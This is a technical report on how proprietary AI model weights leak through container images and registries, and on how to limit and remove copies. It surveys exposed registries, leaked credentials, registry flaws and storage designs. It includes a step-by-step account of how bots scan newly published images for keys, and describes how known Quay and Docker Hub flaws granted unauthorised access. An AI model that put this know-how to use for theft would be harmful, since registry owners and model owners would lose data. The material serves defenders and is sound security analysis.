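Thousands of registries on the internet let anyone download their images, and researchers have found models in some of them. There is far more evidence about passwords and access keys in images than about weights. That evidence is relevant because a key can give access to a company's model store, and the same mistakes put both keys and weight files in public images.

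### Models in open registries

The best count of exposed models is in *Silent Sabotage*, an article from the security company Trend Micro under its TrendAI brand. The company's list of publications dates the article to 4 December 2024, so the figures are two years old.

The researchers scanned all public IPv4 addresses and found 8,817 registries that seemed meant to be private but required no login. They judged that 6,259 of these (71%) would also accept uploads, which would let a stranger replace a model as well as copy it. They inferred this from the registries' replies to different HTTP requests and did not upload anything. An independent researcher who did upload harmless images succeeded at 3,719 of 4,569 open registries (81%), so the estimate is plausible.

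Trend Micro analysed 3,579 registries in depth and found 480 AI-related images containing 1,453 unique models. Nearly half of the models were in ONNX, a format for moving models between machine-learning frameworks. An ONNX file contains the unencrypted weights and a description of the network's structure, so a thief would not have to work out the architecture.

Some of the registries belonged to companies that sell AI surveillance to cities. Trend Micro withheld their names but published examples of what their images contained, including models for face recognition and traffic inspection. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, later accepted the scan as a case study. PromptRiskDB's copy of the case study, *AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack*, also lists models for identity document recognition, object recognition and language tasks.

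Trend Micro contrasts the 480 AI images with none in 2023, but the later search covered 18 times as many registries and was not limited to the cloud. For the earlier search, de Oliveira and Fiser downloaded 20,503 images from 197 registries, all running on cloud services, as they report in *Exposed Container Registries*. AI images surely became more common in between, but the two figures can't show by how much.

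The number of open registries may not have grown as fast as Trend Micro reported. In a later announcement, the company described its total of more than 8,000 as double the number in 2023. But Dahlmanns, Wehrle and colleagues (2023) had already gathered images from 8,076 private registries for a study of secrets in images. Part of the increase could come from differences in how the teams searched.

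The scan doesn't show how valuable the models are, because it counts a public face detector that a company downloaded the same as a model the company spent a year training. The listed uses and the average of three models per image suggest that many were small vision models and few were large language models.

The scan also doesn't show whether anyone stole the models. Trend Micro's researchers write that they spotted the problem before attackers used it, but they don't explain how they know. They also say that registries commonly lack access logs, and without logs an owner could not tell whether a model had been stolen. Outsiders were able to obtain models, since the researchers extracted several themselves.

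The attack in Trend Micro's original article was a simulation in the company's own test environment, and ATLAS classes the case as an exercise. Trend Micro's later announcement, however, describes the ATLAS case as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack".

### Credentials in public images

Four studies have searched large numbers of images for credentials. The oldest is by Dahlmanns and colleagues. Morag (2025), in *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*, reports a search by the security company Flare. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) describes running several automated scanners on the same set of images. Pagani and Ivanov (2026), in *Containers Don't Keep Secrets*, describe a scan by Binarly, another security company.

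| Study | What it searched | What it found | What narrows the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlmanns and colleagues | 337,171 images from Docker Hub and private registries | secrets in 8.5% of images, including 52,107 private keys | more than three years old |
| Morag | images uploaded to Docker Hub in November 2025 | 10,456 images with at least one exposed key | 205 accounts remain after removing less serious findings |
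| *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration* | about 52,900 Docker Hub images | possible secrets in 76.9% of images | most such hits are example keys, test data or public material |
| Pagani and Ivanov | 350 TB of layers from over 90,000 Docker Hub accounts | 98,816 possible secrets | 199 confirmed as working |

The rise from 8.5% to 76.9% is weak evidence that developers have become more careless, because the studies used different images and different rules for what counts as a secret. Flare does not report how many images it searched, so its result can't be converted to a percentage.

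Raw counts of candidate credentials can be misleading. More than 50,000 of Binarly's candidates came from seven files of application data. The researchers tested candidates with harmless requests to the services that had issued them, and 199 worked, about 0.2% of the total. This is a minimum, because they could test only some types of credential, and some that had expired by the time of the scan would have worked when the image first appeared. For example, build systems often use tokens that last only as long as the job. If a job publishes an image containing its token before the job ends, someone watching for new images can use the token until then.

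Of the 199 working credentials, 81 were for AI services. Most of these were OpenAI keys, which let a thief run queries at the owner's expense but not download a model. The 23 tokens for Hugging Face, a platform where companies store and share models, are more worrying because some may give access to private models. Pagani and Ivanov do not report what these tokens gave access to, and their tests usually could not determine a credential's permissions.

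Flare also searched for Hugging Face tokens, as one of 15 types of key. It found almost 4,000 keys for AI services but does not say how many were for Hugging Face. In one case, a company that adapts AI models for its customers had published a GitHub token with full administrative rights over its code and packages.

The keys often leaked because developers copied the whole project folder into the image, including a settings file that held the keys. The same mistake can expose weights. Binarly scanned each layer separately, so it also recovered secrets that a later build step had deleted.

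Flare's most useful finding for a model's owner may be that some personal accounts held company secrets. Flare could link 101 of the 205 accounts to companies and categorised the rest as personal. The chief software architect of a large national bank had an account with more than 430 public images associated with the bank. Another account, probably an employee's or contractor's, contained a Fortune 500 company's credentials, but nothing on it identified the person or the company. A company that searches only its own registries for stray weights would miss accounts like these.

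According to Morag, about a quarter of the developers removed an exposed secret within two days, but most of them did not revoke it, so anyone who had copied it could still use it. Revoking a key makes copies of it useless, but the owner of a model has no equivalent way to disable copies.

### How quickly strangers read a new image

In an experiment at Stony Brook University, Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis measured how soon someone uses a key after it appears in a public image (Markovic, 2026, *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds*). Over four months, they published 300 copies of the official image of nginx, a common web server, on eight registries. Each copy contained decoy keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic. They did not advertise the images.

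The first 100 images went to Docker Hub. Half of the AWS keys were first used within 51 seconds and all of them within 15 minutes; the fastest first use came after 7.86 seconds. Over the whole experiment, more than 140,000 requests from over 5,000 internet addresses used the AWS keys.

From the traffic, the researchers reconstructed how the bots probably work:

1. A bot asks Docker Hub for its list of recently published or updated images.
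2. It fetches an image's manifest and uses the build history to guess which layers contain credentials.
3. It downloads only those layers, unpacks them and searches the files for text that looks like a key.
4. It tests each key with a harmless request, such as asking AWS which account the key belongs to.

The first three steps take a few seconds. The bots almost never ran the images. The researchers had included hidden signals that would go off if someone started a container. None went off in the first round, and only three did in the second.

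Many thieves did not use a working key immediately. Activity on the OpenAI keys came in short bursts after each upload, then stopped for several weeks. About a month after the last upload, one key received 143 requests within a day, which used up its balance. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis suspect that the people who test keys sell them to others who use them later.

The decoys contained no models, so the experiment can't show whether bots would take weights too. Size would slow them down, but at one gigabit per second a 14 GB model takes only about two minutes to download and a 140 GB model about 19 minutes. Storage isn't prohibitive either, since Binarly's 350 TB of layers is as much data as 2,500 models of 140 GB each.

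Selling the model is probably a bigger obstacle. A thief can check whether a key works with one request, and any buyer can spend its balance. To find out what a model is worth, the thief has to load it, work out what it does and test it, which may take an expensive GPU. A model trained on one company's data may interest only a few competitors, and many would be afraid to buy it. Someone running a bot that processes thousands of images a day has little reason to do this, so most automated scanners probably ignore large layers today.

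Someone looking for a particular company's model could use the same method with few changes. Layer sizes and build history make weights at least as easy to find as keys. In the second round, the researchers gave some images names that hinted at sensitive contents. On Docker Hub, these images drew more than twice as many pulls per image as those with bland names, so a repository named after an unreleased model might also attract attention.

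An owner who notices a leaked key can revoke it before someone spends the balance, but an owner who leaks weights has to make the image private before the download finishes. Docker Hub's pull counter runs five to six minutes behind, according to the researchers. At one gigabit per second, someone could download a 14 GB model before the counter moved.

### An old token at an inference provider

Baseten runs other companies' models for them. In July 2026, the security company Strix was considering becoming a customer and first tested Baseten with its own product, an AI agent that looks for security holes. *We wanted to use Baseten for inference* (Schapiro, 2026) describes what the agent found in about 25 minutes, starting with only Baseten's domain name.

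The agent found a Harbor registry in which one project was public. Without an account, it could list the project's repositories and download images, including one called baseten-app. A pair of AWS keys in that image no longer worked, but the image's build history contained a GitHub token because a build command had included its value. The image dated from March 2023, and the token still worked more than three years later.

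The token belonged to an automated account with administrative rights over three repositories, which held Baseten's main product, its cluster configuration, and the package developers use to install its command-line tool. The account could also read and write several other private repositories, and one private repository had a folder for each of several named customers.

Strix stopped there without changing anything or copying the customer repository. Schapiro does not report that anyone took weights. Baseten confirmed that the problem was critical, and by the next afternoon it had closed the project and replaced the token.

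An intruder able to edit the cluster configuration could probably have started their own containers next to customers' models, because Baseten's systems apply that configuration to the machines automatically. Nobody tested this, and other safeguards may have prevented it. Still, customers could have lost weights they had never put in a public image, because Baseten had once put a token in one. Strix sells security testing and had an interest in a dramatic result, but Baseten's response supports Strix's account of the token.

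### Flaws that opened private registries

In the cases so far, someone had left a registry open or published an image. In 2026, researchers also disclosed flaws in registry software that gave outsiders access to images whose owners had correctly made them private.

On 11 November, Red Hat disclosed two critical flaws in Quay. One let an attacker read and overwrite every private image in a registry, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Red Hat Quay Flaw* (2026). Quay accepts an access token if a key it trusts has signed it. The flaw let attackers add their own signing key to the trusted keys, with no expiry date, and then sign tokens for any repository. Quay allows anonymous access by default, which let attackers do this without an account. Turning that setting off still left the registry open to attack by anyone with a valid account.

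Resetting passwords did not end this access. Clients normally exchange a password for a token, but an attacker with a trusted key can sign tokens without a password. Replacing the tokens of robot accounts, which programs use to log in, fails for the same reason. The operator has to remove the planted key and install the fixed version, because otherwise the attacker can plant another key.

Red Hat advises operators to search their audit logs for changes to signing keys that have no expiry date. Such an entry could reveal a planted key, but operators would need records of pulls to find out which models the attacker took. The attacker could have downloaded every model in the registry, including old versions waiting for garbage collection. The flaw also affects the small mirror registry that Red Hat supplies for OpenShift, and registries on internal networks are at risk if untrusted clients can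 reach them.

The other Quay flaw let a user who could create a namespace (here, a named area of the registry) obtain some other tenants' robot tokens, because a faulty search returned robot accounts from namespaces with similar names. With a stolen token, the user could read and overwrite that tenant's images. Changing the tokens helps in this case because the attacker needs them, but an unfixed registry could leak the new ones too.

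The Docker Hub feature that turns a personal account into an organisation had a flaw from 26 August 2024 until Docker fixed it on 30 September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Fixes Critical Two-Year-Old Hub Flaw* (2026). An attacker could create an access token, convert the account and name another user as the new owner. The token then worked as if it belonged to that user, who did not have to agree and was not notified. The two researchers who found the flaw used it to download private images from test accounts whose owners had consented.

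Docker checked every conversion from that period against its logs, looked for tokens used under more than one identity, and examined all of the roughly 304,000 uploads made with transferred tokens. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The last two checks are better at finding tampering than copying. A thief who first used a token after the transfer and only downloaded images would have passed both, though the log comparison might still have caught them.

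Gitea, which teams use to host code on their own servers, includes a container registry. For close to four years, anyone who could reach a Gitea server could pull private images from it without logging in, according to NoScope, the company that found the flaw. SecurityWeek's *Gitea Vulnerability Exposed 30,000 Deployments to Attacks* adds that Forgejo, which shares the code, had the same problem. The 30,000 deployments are installations, many of which may never have stored a private image.

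### Whether anyone has stolen weights from an image

There is no publicly documented case, as of early December 2026, of someone stealing proprietary weights by taking them out of a container image.

The closest case to model weights being found in exposed container images is the breach of the drug company Novo Nordisk. SecurityWeek reports that a group called FulcrumSec claims to have stolen about 1.3 TB of data, including private AI models. Security Affairs' *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data* mentions a model checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights, and about 53 GB of internal container images. The company has neither confirmed nor denied the claims about AI.

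Nothing in these accounts connects the checkpoint with the images. The group says it got in with a GitHub token, copied the company's code and kept finding more credentials in it. According to DataBreaches' *FulcrumSec Leaks Novo Nordisk Data After $25M Demand Goes Unpaid*, the group also claims to have taken over the company's Hugging Face account, which would be a more obvious place to find a checkpoint.

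The lack of documented thefts may mean that few exposed models have been worth stealing, or that nobody noticed. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis could count thefts because using a stolen key means contacting the service that issued it, which can log the request and charge for it. A thief can run stolen weights on a private machine without the owner receiving a log entry or a bill. The only trace may be a single pull recorded by the registry, if the registry keeps a log.

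## What the alternatives to baking cost and which copies they remove

A team that wants fewer lasting copies of its weights has three main alternatives to baking them into the serving image. It can put the weights in a separate image and mount it as an image volume, download them from object storage when each pod starts, or encrypt them and control access to the key. An image volume removes very few copies. Downloading removes most of them but slows restarts. Encryption makes many of the copies useless to a thief.

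| Design | Build caches | Registries and storage | Nodes | Credential needed, and when | How to withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baked weights | the weights, and sometimes their originals | full copies in the registry, its replicas and mirrors | a cached copy that outlasts the pod | registry credential, for the pull | revoke the credential and delete cached images |
| Weights image mounted as a volume | the weights, if a build tool makes the image | as for baked weights | as for baked weights | registry credential, for the pull | as for baked weights, and delete running pods |
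| Download at start | nothing | the bucket, with any old versions and replicas | one copy per pod, which goes when the pod goes | storage credential, at every pod start | remove the storage permission and delete running pods |
| Encrypted layers or files | readable weights, unless the team encrypts them before the build | ciphertext | ciphertext, and usually readable files after unpacking | registry or storage credential for the transfer, and a key for decryption | withhold or destroy the key and delete readable copies |

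The table assumes default settings. Changing the design affects only new releases, because images already pushed stay in their registries and caches.

### A separate image for the weights

With an image volume, a company can keep the model in a repository with a shorter access list than the server's. Rebuilding the server also no longer puts the weights in the build cache.

The weights image may not need a build tool. An example in the Kubernetes design document uses tar to pack two sample files and ORAS, a command-line tool for registries, to upload them. Packaging weights this way leaves no copy in a build cache, but the tar archive stays on the machine until someone deletes it.

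With an image volume, the registry and the nodes hold the same copies as before. According to Kubernetes (2024), the kubelet looks for the volume's registry credentials in the same places as for container images: the node, the service account and the pod's definition. The runtime stores the weights image like any other, and the kubelet garbage-collects it as usual. The developers wanted this, and rejected an outside storage plugin partly because it would have had its own clean-up rules.

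An image volume also changes how a company withdraws access. According to the design document, the kubelet applies the volume's pull policy once per pod, not each time a container starts. A running pod can therefore restart a crashed container without contacting the registry, even if the policy is `Always`. To force a check, the company has to delete the pod.

Administrators may also have to update rules that check the images in a pod's definition, because the weights image is now listed under the pod's volumes. A rule that sets the pull policy to Always for model repositories would miss the weights image if it checks only containers. The built-in AlwaysPullImages controller covers image volumes.

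### Downloading at start

AWS's *Decoupling model artifacts from container image* describes a common arrangement in which the team uploads the model to an S3 bucket and leaves it out of the image, so no build cache or registry stores the weights. When a pod starts, an init container copies the files from the bucket to a temporary volume, where the server reads them.

The temporary volume is an emptyDir, a folder whose contents Kubernetes keeps if a container crashes but permanently deletes when the pod leaves the node. Kubernetes therefore deletes a retired model from the node's file system when the model's last pod leaves, even if the disk has plenty of free space.

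While the pods are running, a node can hold more copies than it would with an image, because each pod has its own folder. Four replicas of a 140 GB model on one node take 560 GB, whereas four pods that mount the same image share one unpacked copy. An operator can keep the folder in memory to avoid writing the weights to disk, but then each pod needs another 140 GB of RAM.

The pod needs a storage credential every time it starts. AWS recommends tying the permission to the pod's service account, and the permission can cover just one folder in the bucket. This limit matters because the init container and the server share that service account, so an intruder who takes over the server can request the same credential.

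Removing the permission stops new pods from downloading the model, but running pods keep their files. Init containers do not run again when only the server restarts, so the team has to delete the pods as well.

When the weights are stored in a bucket instead of the image, the bucket holds the main lasting copy. AWS lists expiry rules and easy replication between regions among the benefits, but acknowledges that managing storage and clean-up repeats work its container registry already does. The expiry rules also need to cover replicas and old file versions.

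Some ways of speeding up downloads create lasting copies again. KServe has an optional cache that loads models from object storage onto chosen nodes in advance. AWS describes a shared network file system that a job fills once and many pods mount. This leaves one copy to delete instead of one per node, but the team has to build its own expiry mechanism. AWS's Mountpoint driver instead lets a server read weights from S3 straight into memory, without a copy on disk.

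Teams that want to keep their models in a registry may get another option. Georgii Kliukovkin, an independent researcher who contributes to KServe, has written a version in which the init container pulls the weights image itself and bypasses the node's image cache. KServe's developers were still reviewing it in July 2026.

### How much time a cached copy saves

In the July 2026 paper, Kliukovkin compared image volumes, modelcars and downloads in KServe. The tests ran on one AWS machine with 32 GB of memory and a disk limited to 125 MiB per second. The registry and the object store were on the same machine. Each test model was a tiny working model padded with random data to 2, 14 or 140 GB. The table shows the median time to the first prediction, in seconds.

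| Delivery | 2 GB, first start | 2 GB, later start | 14 GB, first start | 14 GB, later start | 140 GB, first start | 140 GB, later start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image volume | 38.6 | 11.5 | 443.4 | 11.4 | 4,585.5 | 11.7 |
| Modelcar | 59.6 | 15.4 | 363.3 | 15.2 | 4,603.0 | 15.8 |
| Download | 39.6 | 30.0 | 137.8 | 128.4 | 2,318.8 | 2,441.6 |

On a node that already had the 140 GB image, adding a replica took 11.7 seconds with an image volume. Downloading the weights again took 40.7 minutes, about 208 times as long. Model size made almost no difference to starts from the cached image, because the node did not have to move the weights.

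On the first start, the download took 39 minutes and the image volume took 76. A download writes each byte once, to the pod's folder. With an image volume, containerd writes the layer to its content store, then reads it back and writes the unpacked files, so it writes the data twice.

Pulling the image volume was slow on the test machine because the registry and the object store used the same disk as the node. Counting both reads and writes, the download moved about 280 GB over that disk and the pull about 560 GB. At 125 MiB per second, these transfers take 36 and 71 minutes, close to the measured times. Even so, two starts on the same node took a total of 76.6 minutes with the image volume, compared with 79.3 minutes for two downloads.

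The tests used a single node and single-layer images, and did not load real weights onto a GPU. Kliukovkin also wrote the KServe feature for image volumes that gave the fastest restarts, but has published the data and scripts so others can repeat the measurements.

The slow disk probably affected the results most. For the August 2026 paper on lazy pulling, Kliukovkin used two machines with fast local disks, one for storage and one for the node. The first start with 140 GB took 461 seconds by download and 573 seconds from a single-layer image, only 24% longer. An image with eight layers compressed with zstd took 393 seconds, less than the download.

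Starting from a cached image took about 11 seconds on those machines, so a download took about 42 times as long, rather than 208 times. Each was run only once, but the difference is large enough to matter. Downloading slows startup much less for a company with fast disks and a fast network than the July results suggest.

The cached copy that makes restarts fast also stays on the node after the model is retired. It saves time only while the team might start the model again, so the team can limit how long the node keeps it. For example, a model that shuts down on Friday evening and returns on Monday morning is unused for about 60 hours. With the kubelet's maximum image age set to 72 hours, Monday's start would still be fast, and the kubelet would delete a retired model's cached copy about three days after its last use, provided the kubelet itself did not restart in the meantime.

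The benefit also depends on whether pods return to the same machines. AWS acknowledges that cached images may start faster when pods often do. In a cluster that replaces its nodes every day, most starts need a new transfer anyway, so downloading the weights separately adds little time or may even be faster.

### When the model server is the slow part

The inference engine, the program that runs the model, can take longer to start than the weights take to arrive. *Dissecting LLM Container Cold-Start* (robcronin, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, measured this with the open language model Llama 3.1 8B on an A100 GPU. Each run started with no cached data and pulled its image from a registry in the same region.

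| Engine | Image size | Pull | Start-up | First answer | Total | Total without gzip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | about 14 GB | 140.8 s | 176.0 s | 0.2 s | 317.2 s | 310.9 s |
| llama.cpp | about 8 GB | 88.3 s | 5.3 s | 45.1 s | 138.8 s | 102.4 s |

vLLM compiles code and prepares the GPU before it accepts requests, while llama.cpp starts quickly and loads most of the weights with the first request. Leaving out gzip compression made llama.cpp's start 1.35 times as fast but vLLM's only 1.02 times as fast. The weights used four bits per parameter, and gzip could not make them smaller, so the node spent time decompressing them for nothing. Each result comes from two or three runs, and robcronin treats only the llama.cpp improvement as statistically established.

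If a team deletes its cached images, each server has to pull the image again before it can start. By these measurements, the pull takes 141 seconds and vLLM would take about 176 seconds to start from a cached image, so pulling makes the start 1.8 times as long. At robcronin's estimate of $3 to $4 an hour for an A100 machine, each pull costs 12 to 16 cents. A company that restarts 50 such servers every morning, each on its own machine, would pay about $6 to $8 a day to keep no cached copies overnight.

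That wait is worth accepting if the model is confidential. It would be longer for larger models, and more noticeable if the team saved vLLM's compiled code between runs. According to robcronin, clusters that save this code and also pull images in advance can restart vLLM in 45 to 60 seconds.

### Fast starts with lazy pulling

Lazy pulling makes the first start fast without a cached copy. In Kliukovkin's August tests, pods using eStargz gave their first prediction after about 17 seconds at every size from 2 to 140 GB. However, the prediction needed only the tiny working model, so the node had fetched almost none of the other data.

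With lazy pulling, the delay came later, when a program read all the files. Reading the full 14 GB took 105.3 seconds, compared with 72.4 seconds for an ordinary start, including the whole pull. Lazy pulling was still worthwhile at 2 GB, where a full read took 12 seconds and an ordinary start took 24.5.

At 14 GB, the node read the model through eStargz at about 143 MB per second. A plain download from the same registry reached 518 MB per second, so the network was not the limit. eStargz requests and decompresses many small pieces, and every read passes through an extra program on the node. Even after all the data had arrived, reading it through eStargz took 3.5 times as long as reading ordinary files.

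SOCI fetches the image in the background during start-up. With it, most of the wait came earlier, and the pod with the 14 GB image was ready after 60 to 73 seconds. The choice between the two systems therefore depends on whether a team prefers to wait before the server is ready or when the server first reads the weights.

robcronin's tests with Nydus, another lazy-pulling system, show how much background fetching matters. llama.cpp gave its first answer after 78 seconds with it and 223 seconds without it, compared with 139 seconds for an ordinary pull. vLLM took more than 15 minutes to start with Nydus because it had to read its large software libraries through the same system.

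Lazy pulling suits servers that read only part of an image, because loading all the weights still leaves a full copy on the node.

### Checking that the right weights arrive

Weights are easier to verify in an image, because a team can check which weights a pod will use before Kubernetes assigns it to a node. The pod's definition can name the weights image by digest, and an admission controller can reject the pod if that digest has no valid signature. During the pull, the runtime checks that the bytes match the digest.

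When a pod downloads its weights, its definition usually contains only their address, such as a folder in a bucket, so someone could replace the files after the admission controller has approved the pod. robcronin recommends signed images for this reason and warns that teams lose signatures and build records when they keep weights on a shared drive.

The check on images has gaps too. Kliukovkin notes that current signature checkers need custom configuration to find images that pods mount as volumes. According to containerd's threat model, the runtime checks a blob's digest when it stores the blob, but not every time it reads it. On supported systems, the Linux feature fs-verity can block reads of altered blobs in the content store, but it doesn't protect the unpacked files that the model server reads.

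A team can check a download in a similar way if it records the expected digest in advance. In the July paper, Kliukovkin calculated SHA-256 hashes while downloading 140 GB. The download took 2,219.8 seconds with hashing and 2,220.4 without it, so any added time was below 0.1%. Hashing the files after the download raised the total to 3,406.8 seconds, 53% more, because the files did not fit in memory and the machine had to read them from disk again.

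The check happens later than with an image, so the pod may spend 40 minutes downloading a bad model before the check stops it from starting. Other containers in the pod might also be able to change the files after the check. Kliukovkin has proposed adding the check to KServe, and the project was still reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

Model files can also be signed without an image, using a standard format from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation. But a valid signature does not show that a model is current, so an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older signed version. Kliukovkin's proposal therefore also checks the model's name and, where available, its version.

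For a team able to add these checks, integrity is a weak reason to accept the lasting copies that images create.

### Encrypted layers and files

Encryption leaves the copies in place but makes them unreadable without a key. containerd's *imgcrypt* (2024) demonstrates a tool that encrypts the layers of a finished image for the holder of a particular private key. The registry stores and serves the encrypted layers like any others. In the demonstration, a user without the private key can pull the image but cannot run it.

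Mirrors, replicas and registry backups also receive only ciphertext. Someone who steals a registry password or finds the registry open to the public cannot read the weights without the key.

The encrypted layers in the demonstration are the same size as the originals, so a 140 GB layer would still stand out. Their digests are different, so a search for the original digest won't find them. Because the tool encrypts a finished image, the unencrypted weights also stay on the machine that built it and in the build cache.

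Encrypted weights become readable again on the serving node. By default, according to containerd's *Configure Image Decryption*, the node has access to the keys, for example in a local folder. A decoder turns each encrypted layer into an ordinary archive, which containerd unpacks into the usual snapshot directories. The stored blob remains encrypted, but anyone with root access can copy the unpacked weights without a key.

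A flaw in imgcrypt shows why those unpacked files matter. The tool is supposed to stop users without the key from running an image that another user has already decrypted on the same machine. According to NVD's *CVE-2022-24778* (2022), versions before 1.1.4 checked only the first processor type listed in a multi-platform image. A machine with a different processor might not have the layers for that type. The check then passed, because the image was expected to fail to start without them, and a user without the key could run the version that was already decrypted. Version 1.1.4 fixed the check.

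Destroying every copy of the key makes all the encrypted copies unreadable, including forgotten backups and images at customers' disconnected sites. No other design in the table can do this. Each model needs its own key, because destroying a shared key would also make the models still in use unreadable. Destroying the key does not affect unpacked files, and it does not help if a thief has already copied the key.

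Confidential computing can keep the readable copy away from the node's administrator by using a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the rest. *Encrypted Images*, from the open-source Confidential Containers project, describes decrypting layers inside this environment as they arrive. Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* adds that the protected workload, not the infrastructure's owner, has to pull and store the image.

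To get the key, the workload must prove to a separate key service what hardware it is on and what software it is running, a process called attestation. Confidential Containers uses a service called Trustee, which denies requests without valid evidence by default, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation*. The model's owner can withdraw access by changing the service's policy, but a workload that already has the key can keep using it.

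This protection requires special processors and, for models that run on GPUs, GPUs that support confidential computing. It may also slow restarts. In Kliukovkin's 11.7-second test, a new replica started from readable weights in the node's shared image cache, which is not possible if each replica has to pull and decrypt its own copy.

Encrypting the weight files before they enter an image or a bucket also protects the earlier copies. Alibaba Cloud describes a service that starts with encrypted model files, keeps the keys in a key management service and runs the model on confidential GPU machines. KServe's init container can decrypt downloaded model files inside a trusted execution environment.

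If a team bakes an encrypted file into an image, the build cache, the registry and the node's image cache all receive ciphertext. On an ordinary node, the server could decrypt the file directly into memory and leave no readable copy on disk. The server would need the key to do this, so an intruder who took over the server could get both the key and the weights.

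## How to find and remove every copy when a model is retired

Teams often retire a model by deleting its tag and scaling its deployment to zero, which removes none of the stored copies. In an invented example, a company serves a 7-billion-parameter model, 14 GB at 16 bits, from an image that includes the weights. Copies of the weights are stored in 71 places: three regional registries, two mirrors, build caches on three build machines and in one storage bucket, two node disk images, and all 60 nodes of the cluster.

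Deleting the tag leaves the layers in place, and scaling to zero leaves the image on every node. The table shows the full removal.

| Step | Places that still hold the weights |
|---|---|
| Delete the tag and scale the deployment to zero | 71 |
| Stop builds, replication rules and new pulls | 71 |
| Delete the manifests in all three registries | 71 |
| Collect garbage in all three registries | 68 |
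| Purge the two mirrors | 66 |
| Purge the four build caches | 62 |
| Delete the two node disk images | 60 |
| Clean or replace the 60 nodes | 0 |

One place can hold more than one copy. If every node and disk image holds both the compressed layer and the unpacked files, the company starts with 133 copies.

### Record the hashes first

The digest of the weights layer is the main search key, because registries and containerd's content store both file the layer under that digest. The team should save the manifest and config before deleting anything, since they may be its only record of the digests.

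But a digest identifies only one compressed archive. For the lazy-pulling tests, Kliukovkin packaged the same model as one gzip layer, as eight gzip layers, as eight zstd layers and as an eStargz conversion of the eight gzip layers. This produced 25 layers for one set of weights, and a search for the first layer's digest would find none of the other 24.

The team should therefore record two more kinds of hash. The first is the hash of each layer before compression, which is listed in the image's config and stays the same when someone switches from gzip to zstd. A script can search a registry for this hash by reading every image's config, usually a few kilobytes, without downloading any layers. The second is the SHA-256 hash of each weight file, which stays the same however someone packages it.

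| Change to the copy | Layer digest | Uncompressed layer hash | Weight-file hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied unchanged to another registry | same | same | same |
| Recompressed from gzip to zstd | new | same | same |
| Converted to eStargz, which adds a table of contents to the archive | new | new | same |
| Split from one layer into eight, with each file kept whole | new | new | same |
| Given a new owner or folder | new | new | same |
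| Converted to 8-bit weights | new | new | new |

The last row means that the team needs hashes for every version it made, including the originals from which it converted the model.

Searching by file hash takes longest because a program has to read the files. It can save time by hashing only files with exactly the right number of bytes. At the disk speed Kliukovkin measured on the August test node, about 1,350 MiB per second, reading a 14 GB file takes about 10 seconds and reading 140 GB about 100.

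Some disks need this slower search. Google Cloud's *GKE Disk Image Builder* describes a tool that makes node disks from unpacked snapshots of container images, so searching one of these disks for the layer digest may find nothing.

Image names are less reliable than any of these hashes. Harbor by default drops the first level of an image's path when it copies the image into a chosen namespace, so team-a/chat/model could become archive/chat/model, according to Harbor's *Creating a Replication Rule*. Amazon's registry keeps the name, but the copy arrives without its tag if the destination repository already uses that tag and doesn't allow tags to be moved to another image, according to AWS's *Private image replication in Amazon ECR*.

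A company that has to keep one copy, perhaps for an audit or a lawsuit, should move it to a controlled location at this point and leave it out of the count.

### Stop whatever makes new copies

Next, the team prevents new copies, because copies deleted in later steps might otherwise reappear. It pauses the build jobs, turns off the replication rules, withdraws permission to pull the image, and stops any scheduled job that pulls models onto nodes in advance.

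If the team empties all three registries but forgets to disable the weekly build job and the replication rules, the weights will end up back in all three. The next build will push the image to the first registry, and the rules will copy it to the other two.

AWS warns that copies already in progress may still finish after an administrator removes the permission to replicate. Most take less than 30 minutes, but some take longer, so the team should wait and then check the destination before deleting. Restoring an archived image also triggers replication, and a backfill can copy images that are older than the replication rule.

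Harbor can run a replication rule on a schedule, so if someone deletes only the replica, the next run can copy the image from the source again. Checking the source's settings is not enough to find these rules, because a destination registry can have its own rule that pulls images from the source.

Harbor's event-based replication rules have an option to forward deletions, but its manual and scheduled rules don't. If the team turns off an event-based rule, the forwarding stops too, and the team has to delete the image from each registry itself. Amazon's registry always requires separate deletion because its replication never deletes anything.

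### Empty the registries before the mirrors

In each registry, the team deletes every manifest that lists the weights, including untagged ones. The count stays at 71 because the layers are still in storage. It falls to 68 only after garbage collection has removed those layers from all three registries.

If the layer is still there after garbage collection, a live image, such as another team's demo, probably still uses it. A dry run of Distribution's garbage collector can show which repository holds that image. In the sample output in openSUSE's copy of the guide, each line about a layer the collector will keep starts with the name of a repository that uses it, so the operator can search for the weights digest to find out which team to ask. That team then has to rebuild its image without the retired weights, deploy it and delete the old manifest.

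By default, Quay waits 14 days before it garbage-collects a deleted image. According to Red Hat, users can point a tag at the image again until then. Quay has no command to start garbage collection manually and doesn't report how much space it has freed, although its metrics include the number of deleted blobs. If the company's registries run Quay with this default, the count stays at 71 until the 14 days are over.

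The mirrors come next because an emptied Distribution mirror fetches the image again on the next request if the source still has it.

Mirrors can keep serving an image after it is deleted from the source registry, so they need to be purged separately. Red Hat describes caching every layer as a way to keep images pullable through a Quay mirror when the original registry is unavailable. Purging both mirrors brings the count to 66.

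### Build caches, node disk images and nodes

The team deletes the cached layers, the cache mounts and any finished images on each of the three build machines. It also deletes the cached objects and their old versions from the bucket. Builds have already stopped, so nothing refills the caches. This leaves 62 places to clear. The company could purge the caches earlier, but it has to delete the node disk images before it replaces the nodes.

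Replacing the nodes first would remove 60 old machines, but the 60 new ones would start from the old disk image with the weights already on them, so the number of copies would not change. Google's managed Kubernetes service can also create nodes from a disk image named in a pod's definition, according to Google Cloud's *Use secondary boot disks to preload data or container images*. An old pod definition could therefore bring the model back for as long as the disk image exists.

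Deleting a node disk image can leave its data behind. An Amazon Machine Image (AMI), for example, usually refers to one or more disk snapshots that contain the files. AWS's *Amazon EC2 now enables you to delete underlying EBS snapshots* (2025) explains that customers previously had to delete the snapshots separately, which could leave some abandoned. A company that has removed AMIs for years may still have snapshots containing models it retired long ago.

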